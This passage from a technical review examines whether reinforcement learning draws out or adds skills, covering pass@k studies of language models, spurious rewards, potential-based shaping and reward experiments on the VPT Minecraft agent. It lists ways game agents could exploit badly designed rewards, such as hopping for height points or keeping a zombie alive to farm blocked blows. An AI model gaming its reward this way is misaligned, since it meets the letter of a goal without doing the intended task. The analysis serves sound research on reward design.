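The limit on answer length also affects whether the curves cross. Base models' answers are more rambling, so a tight limit cuts off more of them, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens (pieces of words), 31% of one base model's answers were cut off, compared with 12% for its RL-trained version, DeepScaleR, and the curves did not cross. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the curves clearly crossed on the same problems.

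Yang then ran a cleaner comparison, with 1,060 competition problems that didn't overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and the 32,000-token limit:

| RL-trained model | Parameters | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Confirmed crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
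| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues made the best-known case against Yue and colleagues. As Yang recounts, they argue that earlier RL runs were too short and that prolonged training on varied tasks expands what a model can solve. On the competition mathematics problems, ProRL gained the most reliability of the four models but still lost some coverage, which counts against the claim for that kind of task. It leaves open whether ProRL gained new abilities in other kinds of task, where the base model may have had more to learn. On programming problems, Yang found that ProRL improved pass@1 with no confirmed loss at larger *k*.

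The losses were concentrated in a few problems. After 128 attempts each, DeepScaleR and ProRL had both failed on 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once. Yang's figures imply that DeepScaleR had also solved 12 problems that the base model had not, and ProRL 11. Some of the 33 failures will be bad luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average will fail all of another 128 about 37% of the time. But luck can't explain the clearest cases. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

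On the lost problems, the trained models finish their answers normally but mostly repeat a single wrong answer. For nine problems that ProRL had lost, Yang gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model. Even with the first 4,096 tokens supplied, ProRL reached the right answer only 17% of the time. On average, though, RL improved results on hard problems as well as easy ones.

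*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, based on one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks. RL helps when the model's most common answer is right, and does harm when the model sometimes gives the right answer but gives a wrong one more often. Repeated attempts are most useful in the second case, so the damage shows up there at large *k*.

Yang also trained small models under controlled conditions and sampled up to 4,096 attempts at each of the hardest of 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and still trailed it by 10 to 17 problems at 4,096. A model trained to copy worked solutions stayed ahead throughout. GRPO had cut the average number of different answers per problem from 18 to about four.

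Measuring effects this small requires a large test set. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports an experiment, costing about three dollars, in which RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 out of 30, so the whole drop may come from a single problem, though the paper calls the result decisive evidence that RL sharpens.

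### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds something

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems instead of totals. Some problems that the base model had failed in all of 256 attempts became solvable during RL, but a larger number stopped being solved as training went on, which hid the gain. Training only on the hardest problems, those with no successes in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's. Coverage therefore doesn't have to shrink, and it depends partly on which problems the model is trained on.

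A base model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256, and a 23% chance of solving the problem in a second run, which would look like a new skill gained without any training. A fair count of new skills therefore needs a second run of the base model for comparison. No number of failed attempts shows that a skill is strictly absent, because a language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. The useful question is whether RL can bring out something that nobody could have found in the base model with a realistic amount of sampling.

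Tasks with many steps are the most likely place to find this. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. They measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each may use up to *T* rounds of searching. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first search for the director's name, so one search per attempt is not enough, however many attempts it makes.

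On 100 questions of this kind, with 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds per attempt, the base model solved 77 and the RL-trained one 81. After RL, the model solved five new questions and failed one it had solved before. The two models were about equal at small *k* and the gap widened as *k* grew, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. But the models differed on only six questions, and if RL made no difference to coverage, a split at least as lopsided as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that RL had shifted the model towards strategies it already used, mainly better ways of combining what it had retrieved.

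Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, argue that the apparent limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards. In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. A reward for complete success failed to teach it, while a dense reward, which also pays for partial progress, raised the rate to nearly 50%. A 0.5% rate gives a pass@256 of about 72%, so the base model could already produce this behaviour. But the same method can teach behaviours that the base model practically never completes. If a task had ten steps and the model got each right 10% of the time, it would complete the task once in ten billion attempts. If a reward for each step raised every step to 90%, the model would complete the task 35% of the time, which would be a new ability in practice even though RL had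 added no new step.

Researchers have tried to isolate what reinforcement learning adds by teaching models simple skills and then rewarding combinations of them. The best-known example is *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), which uses made-up operations on strings of letters. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses the task and describes it as having 24 fixed operations, several of which may be nested in a question so that the output of one becomes the input of another. In the 2025 paper, a model that already knew the operations learned to combine them through RL.

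*Select and Improve* (2026) found something different with chains of algebra problems. Its models first learned from worked examples, then practised longer chains through RL. RL extended the skill to harder chains when the examples had included some two-part chains, but brought no improvement when they had included only single problems, even though the models could do every part. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the earlier result, but the tasks differ, so both findings may be right. A model may need to chain steps correctly at least occasionally before RL can improve this skill, which would match VPT's trouble with smelting iron.

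*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary RL, and larger models improved too. *Composition-RL* suggests that the gains may come from new skills, but average accuracy can't show that, because greater reliability on each problem could account for the whole improvement. Raising the success rate on each problem from 74% to 89% would raise the rate for a chain of three from about 40% to 70%. Measuring pass@k on the chains would help to distinguish new skills from greater reliability.

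### Rewards that carry no information

If RL mostly brings out what a model already has, an uninformative reward might sometimes do the job. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with five different rewards. It began at 49.4% on MATH500:

| What earned the reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
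| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing; the reward was random | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

A random reward can't teach a model which answers are right, so the 21-point gain must come from something the model already had. The effect depends heavily on the model, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the uninformative rewards. The gains also shrank on AIME problems from 2025, which were written after the model's training data was collected. On those problems, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

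Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a word's probability has risen by more than that, a positive advantage can't raise it further, but a negative one can still lower it. Once the probability has fallen by more than 20%, the reverse holds. Random rewards therefore tend to move words back towards their old probabilities. But a word that starts at 85% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it past 100%, so clipping can only push its probability up, and over many updates common choices become more common.

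For this model, one such choice was to write Python code while reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% after. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without code 28.0%. Writing code more often seems to explain only part of the improvement. If the accuracy of each kind of answer stayed the same, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would add about 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, and raising it to 100% would add under 12.

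*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 55% of the MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 4% for a Llama model. The review also reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have located the layers through which training activates memorized answers. By contrast, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and its researchers believe that their own training data was uncontaminated. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though the model hardly ever wrote code. *Checking the Checkers*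 considers the question open because the studies differ in models, prompts and settings.

Changing only the prompt produces gains of similar size. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one worked example in the prompt raised the same model's score on MATH500 from 51.0% to 75.4%. About a fifth of the model's answers had been getting repetitive, which may have kept some of them from reaching a final result. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat prompting with a few examples before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

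So a large part of what RL appeared to teach this model was elicitation, or possibly recall of the test. The 21-point gain from random rewards shows how much this model's score on this test could rise without instruction. It isn't evidence about other models or about skills this model had not begun to learn, so it doesn't show that RL with correct rewards never teaches anything.

### What carries over to Minecraft

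In Minecraft too, success under repeated sampling can show that a model already has a skill. If VPT's pre-trained model climbs out of a pit on a pillar even once in 256 attempts, and does so too neatly for chance, it can pillar jump. Repeated sampling can also reveal skills that the model rarely shows. If the few crafting tables it made were spread evenly over its hour-long runs, about 17% of runs contained one, and ten runs would have an 85% chance of containing at least one.

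The argument that RL only sharpens is harder to apply to the diamond pickaxe. The RL-trained agent makes one in 2.5% of episodes, so its pass@100 is about 92%. The pre-trained model never completed the steps for smelting iron in its ordinary runs, and a diamond pickaxe takes many more steps. Its pass@k would probably be close to zero at any *k* a laboratory could practically run. By the practical test, further training added this ability. But people in the videos had shown each step, and the rewards for intermediate items let RL strengthen the steps one at a time, as in the ten-step example. The result doesn't suggest that RL could have supplied a step the model never tried.

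Narrower coverage after RL in language models is analogous to the loss of a minor skill, such as pillar jumping, in the diamond agent. But a correct answer to a mathematics problem the model no longer solves would have earned a reward if the problem had come up in training, whereas pillar jumping itself never earned one. If RL can make a model stop producing the kind of answers it was rewarded for, an unrewarded habit seems at least as likely to be lost. This is an argument by analogy, and the size of the loss in language models, a few problems in every hundred, doesn't predict the size of the loss in VPT.

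Measuring pass@k for VPT would take much longer. An ordinary run takes up to an hour of play, so 256 attempts would take up to 256 hours. Staged starts would allow shorter runs, but a short time limit, which corresponds to *T* in Zhai and colleagues' measure, rules out some skills. Even a proficient player takes well over two minutes to make a stone pickaxe from nothing, so no number of 30-second runs would reveal that skill. Time limits can also distort comparisons, as token limits can. If the RL-trained agent simply acts faster, the pre-trained one will run out of time more often and appear less capable.

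Success is also hard to check, because the game doesn't count pillars or blocked blows. If a program detects them, its mistakes accumulate over repeated runs, just as lucky guesses do. If it wrongly reports a success in one run out of 1,000, an agent with no skill has a 23% chance of at least one false success in 256 runs. A person should therefore watch every run the program marks as successful, which is manageable when successes are rare.

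Nobody appears to have published a pass@k comparison of VPT before and after RL on any of the three skills. Yang's analysis suggests that once each problem has enough attempts to cover the *k* of interest, adding problems is more useful than adding attempts. For pillar jumping, 64 attempts of 30 seconds in each of 300 pits would take 160 hours of play per model, far less than the 2,500 hours that Baker and colleagues used for ordinary runs. The existing evidence is much more limited. Zheng and colleagues' pillar test had 30 runs, and a model that builds a pillar in 1% of runs would fail all 30 about 74% of the time.

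## Drawing skills out by changing the reward

A staged test could show that VPT can pillar jump, but the trained agent still has little reason to do it while its reward does not account for the skill. A designer can reward the behaviour itself, for instance with a point for every block the agent places underfoot in mid-air, or reward an outcome that requires it, such as getting out of a pit. A third option is to keep the original goal and add rewards that guide learning towards it, as in reward shaping.

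All three work only if the agent tries the skill now and then. They differ in how easily an agent can earn the reward without doing what the designer wanted. These examples are illustrations, and nobody appears to have trained VPT on them:

| Skill | Reward for the behaviour | How an agent could abuse it | Reward for an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar jumping | A point per block placed underfoot in mid-air | Dig the block out and place it again | Leaving a pit with unbreakable walls |
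| Shielding, with a shield | A point per blow blocked | Keep a zombie alive so that it goes on striking | Full health after a minute near a zombie |
| Shielding, with a barrier | A point per block placed between agent and attacker | Place and remove the same block | No damage before dawn |
| Parkour | A point per gap jumped | Jump back and forth over one gap | Reaching a tree on a distant platform |

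Outcome rewards are harder to abuse, but the agent may reach the outcome some other way. For example, it can stay healthy near a zombie by running away or killing it. If the agent almost never reaches the outcome, it gets almost no feedback.

### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe to add. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a score for how promising each situation *s* looks. Moving from *s* to the next situation s′ then earns an extra reward of

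F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, 0.999 per action for VPT. Over an episode of *T* actions, the discounted extras add up to

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential of the final situation to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That depends on where the agent started and not on what it did, so the extras change every policy's total by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a useful caution. Single steps around a loop can still earn a positive extra, but the agent can't raise its total by going round and round.

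Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward for moving between situations can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace several well-known shaping failures to such rewards.

Shaping can still speed up learning a great deal, because the hint arrives at once. For a single step with reward *r* and predicted value *V*, the surprise (how far events exceed the value function's prediction) is

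δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

At the start of training the value function holds no information, so an action that leads somewhere useful produces no learning signal until a reward arrives. Adding F supplies a reward immediately. Once the value function has adapted to the shaped reward, it predicts V(s) − Φ(s) instead of V(s). Substituting that and F into the formula cancels every Φ and leaves the original δ. F therefore affects learning mostly early on, and its effect fades as the agent learns which situations are promising. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves a version of this for methods that learn a value for every action. A learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates include the potential.

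Shaping can therefore help the agent discover that a pillar leads back to its crafting table, but it can't make pillar jumping worthwhile in an episode where climbing leads to nothing useful.

The guarantee also covers only the best policy, not how the agent learns it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of a navigation task with lava, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal. Stepping into lava ends the episode and resets the potential from a negative value to zero, so the agent receives a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, that reward is 0.5, while the best step forward earns at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total from shaping, so only the task reward separates them. An agent with an untrained value function can't yet account for this, so it could first learn to walk into lava.

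The designer doesn't need a perfect potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets its potentials from a model trained on images and text, and notes that the guarantee holds even when the potential is wrong or changes during training. Some attempts to extend the theory have failed, though. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one method for turning any reward into a potential can change the best policy. A later method avoids this by shrinking the extra reward to zero by the end of training.

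In *HiSTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) use a closely related scheme on the kind of task VPT failed at. Their Minecraft agent gets a progress score in crafting and smelting menus, based on whether it has the right materials, has put them in the right slots and has started the process. Each step earns the change in that score, so the agent can't collect reward repeatedly by staying at a stage it has already reached. VPT received no reward for moving ore into a furnace until an ingot came out, whereas this scheme would have rewarded the first correct slot. Tang and colleagues also check that the finished item has reached the inventory. Their formula leaves out γ and doesn't take the score back when an attempt ends, so an agent that fills the slots and then stops keeps some reward. The network that controls the keyboard and mouse, tested without the planner that normally directs it,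 succeeds on 85% of a set of 20 short tasks. But it went through two stages of supervised training first, and that figure doesn't show how much the progress score contributed.

### A height reward for pillar jumping

If a designer wants the agent to pillar jump and rewards it with 0.1 points for every block of height it gains, with no penalty for coming down, the agent can collect points by hopping on the spot. A jump takes a little over half a second, so in ten minutes the agent could hop about 1,000 times and earn 100 points, four times what the diamond agent averaged from all its items.

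Potential-based shaping closes this loophole. Let Φ be 0.1 times the agent's height above the floor of a ten-block shaft. The agent gains about 1 point by climbing to the top and loses about the same by falling back. It also loses a little by staying at the top, where each action gives a reward of 0.999 × 1 − 1 = −0.001. After discounting, these small losses eventually cancel the gain from the climb, so an agent that climbs and an agent that stays on the floor both end with a shaping total of zero. (At VPT's ten-minute time limit, 0.999¹²⁰⁰⁰ of the final potential, or about six millionths, would be left over.) Climbing is worthwhile only if there is something useful at the top, such as the crafting table the agent needs for a stone pickaxe.

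A designer who wants the agent to build pillars even when they lead nowhere has to change the goal being rewarded. A reward of 0.1 for each new record height would do this, because hopping earns nothing after the first jump and the agent keeps what it has earned. But in open country the agent can also set records by walking up a hill, or by climbing trees, village roofs and staircases dug into a cliff. VPT's pre-trained model already crosses uneven ground, so it would try hills far more often than pillars, and the reward would strengthen that habit.

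The designer can keep the agent from climbing the hill by starting it in a pit with unbreakable walls, or can reward only the height it gains by placing blocks under itself in a single column. The pit is simpler, but an agent trained only in pits may not build pillars anywhere else. Rewarding only that height works in any terrain, but the program must track who placed each block. This reward also comes close to rewarding pillar jumping directly, so the agent will probably build pillars that serve no purpose.

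As a compromise, the designer could add a temporary bonus for pillar jumping early in training, giving the agent practice it would not otherwise have had. After the bonus is removed, the skill should last if it has begun to earn ordinary reward by then, but will decay if it goes unrewarded.

### Three attempts to retrain VPT

One small research team has described three experiments in which it changed VPT's reward. The team used the same family of RL methods as Baker and colleagues, with a KL penalty that kept the policy in each phase of training close to the policy from the phase before.

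**Survival and exploration.** The first experiment started from the diamond agent and replaced its reward:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Staying alive for one action | 0.0002 |
| Entering a new area of 4 by 4 blocks | 2 |
| Finding a new biome (a type of landscape) | 100 |
| Each point of damage | −2 |
| Death | −300 |

The team began 70% of episodes at night because an agent that died in the dark would otherwise restart by day and get too little practice with monsters. They report that the agent learned to seek out unexplored areas, to avoid monsters, drowning and falls, and to behave differently by day and by night. They give no figures for the improvement, so its size is unknown.

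They mention neither shields nor walls, and the reward gave the agent little reason to use a wall. Staying alive for 12,000 actions, or ten minutes, earns only 2.4 points, about as much as entering one new area. An agent that shuts itself in and misses 50 new areas loses out on 100 points, the same as for missing a single biome. Death subtracts 300 points, so sheltering raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of death by more than 33 percentage points, for example from 50% to below 17%. The required drop falls to about 29 percentage points if the damage leading up to death is included, which subtracts another 40 points when the agent starts with full health. In most situations, the agent earns more by moving on and keeping away from monsters than by hiding, and the team describes the trained agent as behaving this way.

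The second experiment divided making an iron sword into five phases and rewarded different materials in each. The agent made no meaningful progress across a wide range of settings. It either kept its original behaviour or deteriorated into random wandering.

The team suggests that VPT contains a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. On this account, pre-training gave the network a goal of its own, imitating people, and it kept pursuing that goal despite the new reward. The results don't require this explanation. A network that has only learned which keys people press will also keep pressing them until training changes the probabilities, and there are three reasons, all more ordinary, why training might not have changed them.

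The most important possible explanation is lack of exploration. Each phase lasted 10,000 game steps, with ten games running in parallel. Even if every game ran for all 10,000 steps, the total would be about 83 minutes of play per phase, compared with over 230,000 hours in VPT's RL run. The team acknowledges that the agent was very unlikely to find the necessary behaviour by chance. If it never did, the reward had nothing to reinforce, whatever goals the network might have had.

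The rewards may also have harmed training. The team made them much larger than VPT's to override existing habits, subtracting 0.1 points for every game step and 50 for dying. With VPT's discount factor, losing 0.1 points per step forever is worth −0.1/0.001 = −100 points. If death ended the episode, an agent could therefore avoid up to 100 points of step penalties by taking the 50-point penalty for dying. Large rewards also overwhelm a KL penalty, and VPT's own runs show that oversized updates can badly damage the policy. Training signals that were either too weak to change the policy or strong enough to wreck it would produce the two failures that the team saw.

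The third possible explanation is the starting model, but it is unclear which one the team used. They say they generally fine-tuned the diamond agent, but for this experiment they mention weights from early-game training. The early-game model got no further than crafting tables before RL, so if they used it, it is unsurprising that it didn't reach iron in so little time. The diamond agent made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, and a sword takes only two ingots and a stick. If they used that agent, specialization might explain why it kept making pickaxes, but it should at least have earned the rewards for materials.

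Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the agent two ingots, a stick and a crafting table, then rewarding it for crafting a sword. If it learned quickly, the earlier problem was reaching that situation. If it kept finding new ways to pursue some other goal whenever researchers blocked the old ones, the idea of an inner goal would deserve more attention.

In the third experiment, the team rewarded the diamond agent for collecting items: 1 point for common ones such as dirt, 5 for less common ones such as coal, and 25 for rare ones. They hoped it would learn to protect itself, since a dead agent can't collect anything. The agent gathered both common and rare materials well, but it neither ate nor built shelters and kept dying from hunger or at night.

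They conclude that some complex behaviours may be effectively unlearnable by standard RL unless the agent starts from demonstrations or the designer breaks up the reward. One experiment can't support a conclusion that broad. Because future rewards are discounted, the value of safety depends on how much the agent expects to collect soon. If it collects a point every five seconds, all its future rewards are worth about 10 points, so it would lose only that much even if death ended the episode. The survival reward deducted 300 points for a death. Comparing the two experiments suggests that rewarding safety directly works better than rewarding another goal and hoping safety will follow. However, the training runs may have differed in other ways, and neither produced any shielding.

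### Rewards from a model that has watched videos

Writing a separate reward program for every skill takes effort, and some goals, such as building an attractive house, are hard to check with a program. In *MINEDOJO* (2022), Fan, Wang and colleagues trained a model called MineCLIP to supply the reward instead. It learned from 640,000 short clips of Minecraft videos paired with what the narrator was saying at the time. MineCLIP scores how well the last 16 frames of play match a written goal, and the agent receives that score as its reward.

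They trained new agents with this score and compared them with agents trained on hand-written rewards. The MineCLIP agents also received a reward for success on these tasks:

| Task | MineCLIP and success | Hand-written reward | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0% |
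| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |

Each result averages three training runs, some of which differed widely. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards over eight tasks and call them comparable. With so few tasks, such a test would miss quite large differences, and the hand-written reward did far better on the two sheep tasks. The results are clearer in the last column, where on most tasks these agents learned almost nothing from a reward for final success because they hardly ever succeeded by chance.

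MineCLIP might be a poor guide to pillar jumping. One of its two versions averages the frames and ignores their order, so it gives a clip of an agent going up the same score as that clip played backwards. The other version takes order into account, but a 16-frame clip at 20 frames a second lasts less than a second, or about one jump. An agent could probably get a decent score by looking down at dirt and jumping, without building a pillar.

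Fan and colleagues also used MineCLIP to judge success on tasks that no program could check, such as digging a hole. Its judgments matched people's almost perfectly on 200 recordings per task. But an agent trained to raise MineCLIP's score may find scenes that score highly even though the task isn't done, and those recordings may not have included such scenes. It would be safer to use a judge that wasn't used in training.

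### Starting from VPT makes the difference

Fan and colleagues' agents had not imitated human play, so their results are about teaching skills. *LiFT* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied MineCLIP rewards to VPT itself. A language model proposed tasks from a list of nearby objects, such as milking a cow when the list contained a cow and a bucket. The agent received the task as text, and MineCLIP supplied the reward. Nam and colleagues froze VPT's weights and trained only small added layers and a value function, with a KL penalty to limit forgetting.

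After 300 rounds of training, the agent succeeded in 50% of attempts at eight basic tasks, compared with 19% for VPT without further training. Training on tasks written by people, instead of tasks suggested by the language model, produced almost the same result, 49%. In a shorter comparison of 100 rounds, the agent that started from VPT reached 42%, while one that started from random weights never succeeded.

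This is some of the best evidence that a new reward can build on what VPT learned from videos, though VPT may have had only a general ability to learn these tasks quickly, not the skills themselves. The comparison with VPT before this training also favors the new agent, because it had information about the task and VPT takes no instructions.

To make the reward work, Nam and colleagues averaged the score over time, ignored low values, and rewarded the agent only when the score beat its previous best. This prevents the agent from being rewarded repeatedly for the same scene. Without it, success fell from 42% to 33%. Even the adjusted reward often peaked when the agent did something related to the task, not when it completed the task. Nam and colleagues suspect this is partly because narrators often explain an action well after performing it.

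### Paying for novelty

All these rewards require a person or a model to specify a goal. A novelty reward does not, because the agent receives it for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. This makes it attractive for finding latent skills, since nobody can list every skill an agent might have picked up from 70,000 hours of video.

Nam and colleagues tested it as a comparison, again starting from VPT. One version rewarded the agent for making its views as varied as possible, and another measured variety using MineCLIP's description of each view. The two versions succeeded in 14% and 16% of attempts at the eight tasks, slightly less than the 19% for VPT with no further training. The agents wandered over large areas or stared at different creatures, which were easy ways to see new things but had little to do with tasks such as milking cows.

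The test measured success on particular tasks, so the novelty-trained agents might have shown other skills that it didn't count. A more basic problem is that new views are a poor measure of new behaviour. Raising a shield changes only a small part of the picture, far less than turning around does. Pillar jumping gives the agent a new view, but so does walking, which takes less effort. Parkour is the most likely of the three skills to be drawn out by a reward for novelty, because a jump can open up places that the agent can't reach on foot.

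A designer could instead measure variety in what the agent does to the world, counting new combinations such as "blocked an arrow" or "stood on a column of its own blocks". The designer would then have to do part of the work of naming skills again. The survival team also rewarded novelty, in the form of new areas and biomes, and this produced an agent that explores, as one would expect.

### Rewards written as programs

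In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) have a language model invent skills and write each as a short program. The program checks whether the agent has succeeded and lists what it needs first, with a pointer to another skill for each missing item. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, the agent needs wood, stone and a crafting table nearby. If it has no stone, the program sets it the task of mining some, and if it also has no wooden pickaxe, the program has it make one first. The agent earns a reward for each step.

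A proposed skill may sound sensible but be impossible, so CODE-SHARP tests each one by training a copy of the agent with the new skill included. It keeps the skill only if the skill's success rate rises by at least 5 percentage points. It gives larger rewards for skills that the agent rarely completes, up to ten times the reward for a skill it always completes.

When the agent reaches a rare situation, the system also becomes more likely to choose a task that the situation makes possible. Applied to VPT, this rule would give the agent a shielding task whenever it happened to find or make a shield, instead of letting it keep looking for diamonds.

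Bornemann and colleagues tested the method on Craftax-Classic, a simplified two-dimensional game of gathering and crafting. The median success rate across its 22 standard achievements was about 95%, and the agent made iron pickaxes in over 94% of attempts and found diamonds in 16%. The median fell to 38.9% when each program listed a complete fixed sequence of steps instead of checking what was still missing. In a longer run on an extended version of the game, the system generated a skill for placing a torch at the edge of the lit area, which led the agent to explore dark mines. The diamond agent, which received no reward for placing torches, rarely placed any.

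These agents began with random weights, so they learned the skills instead of revealing ones they already had. Craftax also lets an agent craft an item with one command, while VPT has to drag ingredients around a menu. But the programs would suit VPT. One for pillar jumping could require the agent to stand five blocks higher on a column it had placed, so walking up a hill would earn no reward. It could also send the agent to collect dirt if it had too few blocks.

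### How many skills need their own reward?

It would be convenient if rewarding a few skills also brought out others. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *GROW*, provide encouraging evidence from a much newer Minecraft agent, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that takes written instructions. It first imitated 3 million examples of play. RL then rewarded it on only eight tasks: mining two kinds of block, making a furnace and an iron pickaxe, smelting two items, and killing two kinds of monster. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues tested the result on over 800 tasks:

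| Type of task | Trained tasks, before and after RL | Other tasks, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and mining blocks | 35% → 90% | 41.9% → 59.2% |
| Crafting and smelting | 10% → 92.5% | 21.3% → 68.2% |
| Combat | 45% → 85% | 19.8% → 47.5% |

Practice on four menu tasks more than tripled the agent's success on the other menu tasks. An agent can't learn hundreds of recipes by practicing four, so it had probably learned many of them through imitation but couldn't carry them out reliably. RL seems to have improved its handling of menus, which helped with every recipe. This is consistent with elicitation, though Wu and colleagues don't report whether the original agent would have succeeded at the same tasks given many attempts.

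The agent also needed no reward shaping, unlike Fan and colleagues' agents, which learned almost nothing when rewarded only for success. This agent had plenty of successes to reinforce because imitation had already brought its success rate on the trained tasks to between 10% and 45%. When Wu and colleagues lowered the discount factor γ from 0.995 to 0.9, so that credit halved every 7 steps instead of every 138, the final score on menu tasks dropped from 68.4% to 34.9%.

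VPT became more specialized under RL, while this agent improved on tasks outside its training. Instructions probably explain part of the difference, because they let one network mine or craft depending on what it is told to do. The tests also covered only the three types of task that RL had rewarded. A combat task ends when the target dies, so an agent can pass without ever raising a shield. A rise in the average can hide losses on individual tasks.

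Training one skill may not so easily bring out others that depend on different movements. In *Parkour in the wild*, Rudin, He and colleagues (2025) taught a four-legged robot to cross rubble, gaps and walls. They began with nine separate policies, for skills such as climbing, jumping and crossing narrow beams. Each policy needed its own curriculum, reward adjustments and training procedure, a process the researchers call "lengthy and cumbersome". For low walls, for example, they started training from the weights of the climbing policy. The policies did poorly outside their own terrain. The jumping policy crossed 98.4% of gaps but never managed a climb.

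A policy trained with RL from random weights on all the terrains at once solved some and stayed stuck on others. Rudin and colleagues also trained a policy with RL to choose among the nine finished specialists. It stopped using some of them, even though their skills were intact and it could still select them, so it always failed on the terrains they were for.

The successful approach was to train a single network to imitate all nine specialists, then improve it with RL on a mixture of terrains. This stage used the same reward on every terrain, mainly for reaching a target position, with penalties for strain and collisions. Imitation alone got the robot through a mixed obstacle course in 5.8% of simulated attempts, and RL raised that to 98.5%. The final network also matched or beat the specialists on their own terrain. So the specialists' rewards were necessary to create the skills, but one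 outcome reward was enough to keep and combine them, as long as the training terrain required them all.

The mixture could contain only a little of each. Rudin and colleagues later added a terrain where the robot had to climb down onto stepping stones, and this terrain made up 3% of the training data. Success there rose from 54.4% to 92.4% and barely changed on other terrains. A Minecraft designer could similarly set aside a few percent of RL episodes for pits, zombies and gaps, and reward the agent for getting out of the pit, staying unharmed by the zombies or crossing the gap. The robot's network, however, already had the movements when this training began. VPT probably has the movements for pillar jumping, but it is only a guess that it has those for parkour, so the designer might first have to add recordings of people making the jumps.

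## Drawing skills out with instructions and goal examples

A reward can strengthen a skill only after the agent has performed it by chance. An instruction removes the need to wait for this. A goal-conditioned policy receives a goal along with the game image, and it can learn what the goal means from recordings alone. The goal can be text, a video clip or a list of numbers.

### What a goal adds to imitation

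Suppose that players standing on a plain with dirt in hand build a pillar one time in 50, and otherwise walk off, dig or start a house. (The number is invented.) A perfect clone of those players would also build a pillar one time in 50. Its technique could be flawless and the skill would still look rare, because the cloned policy mixes together everything people do in that situation:

π(a | o) = Σ_g P(g | o) π(a | o, g).

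Here *g* is the player's goal, and *o* is everything the agent has seen so far. VPT learned the left-hand side, and a goal input selects a single term on the right.

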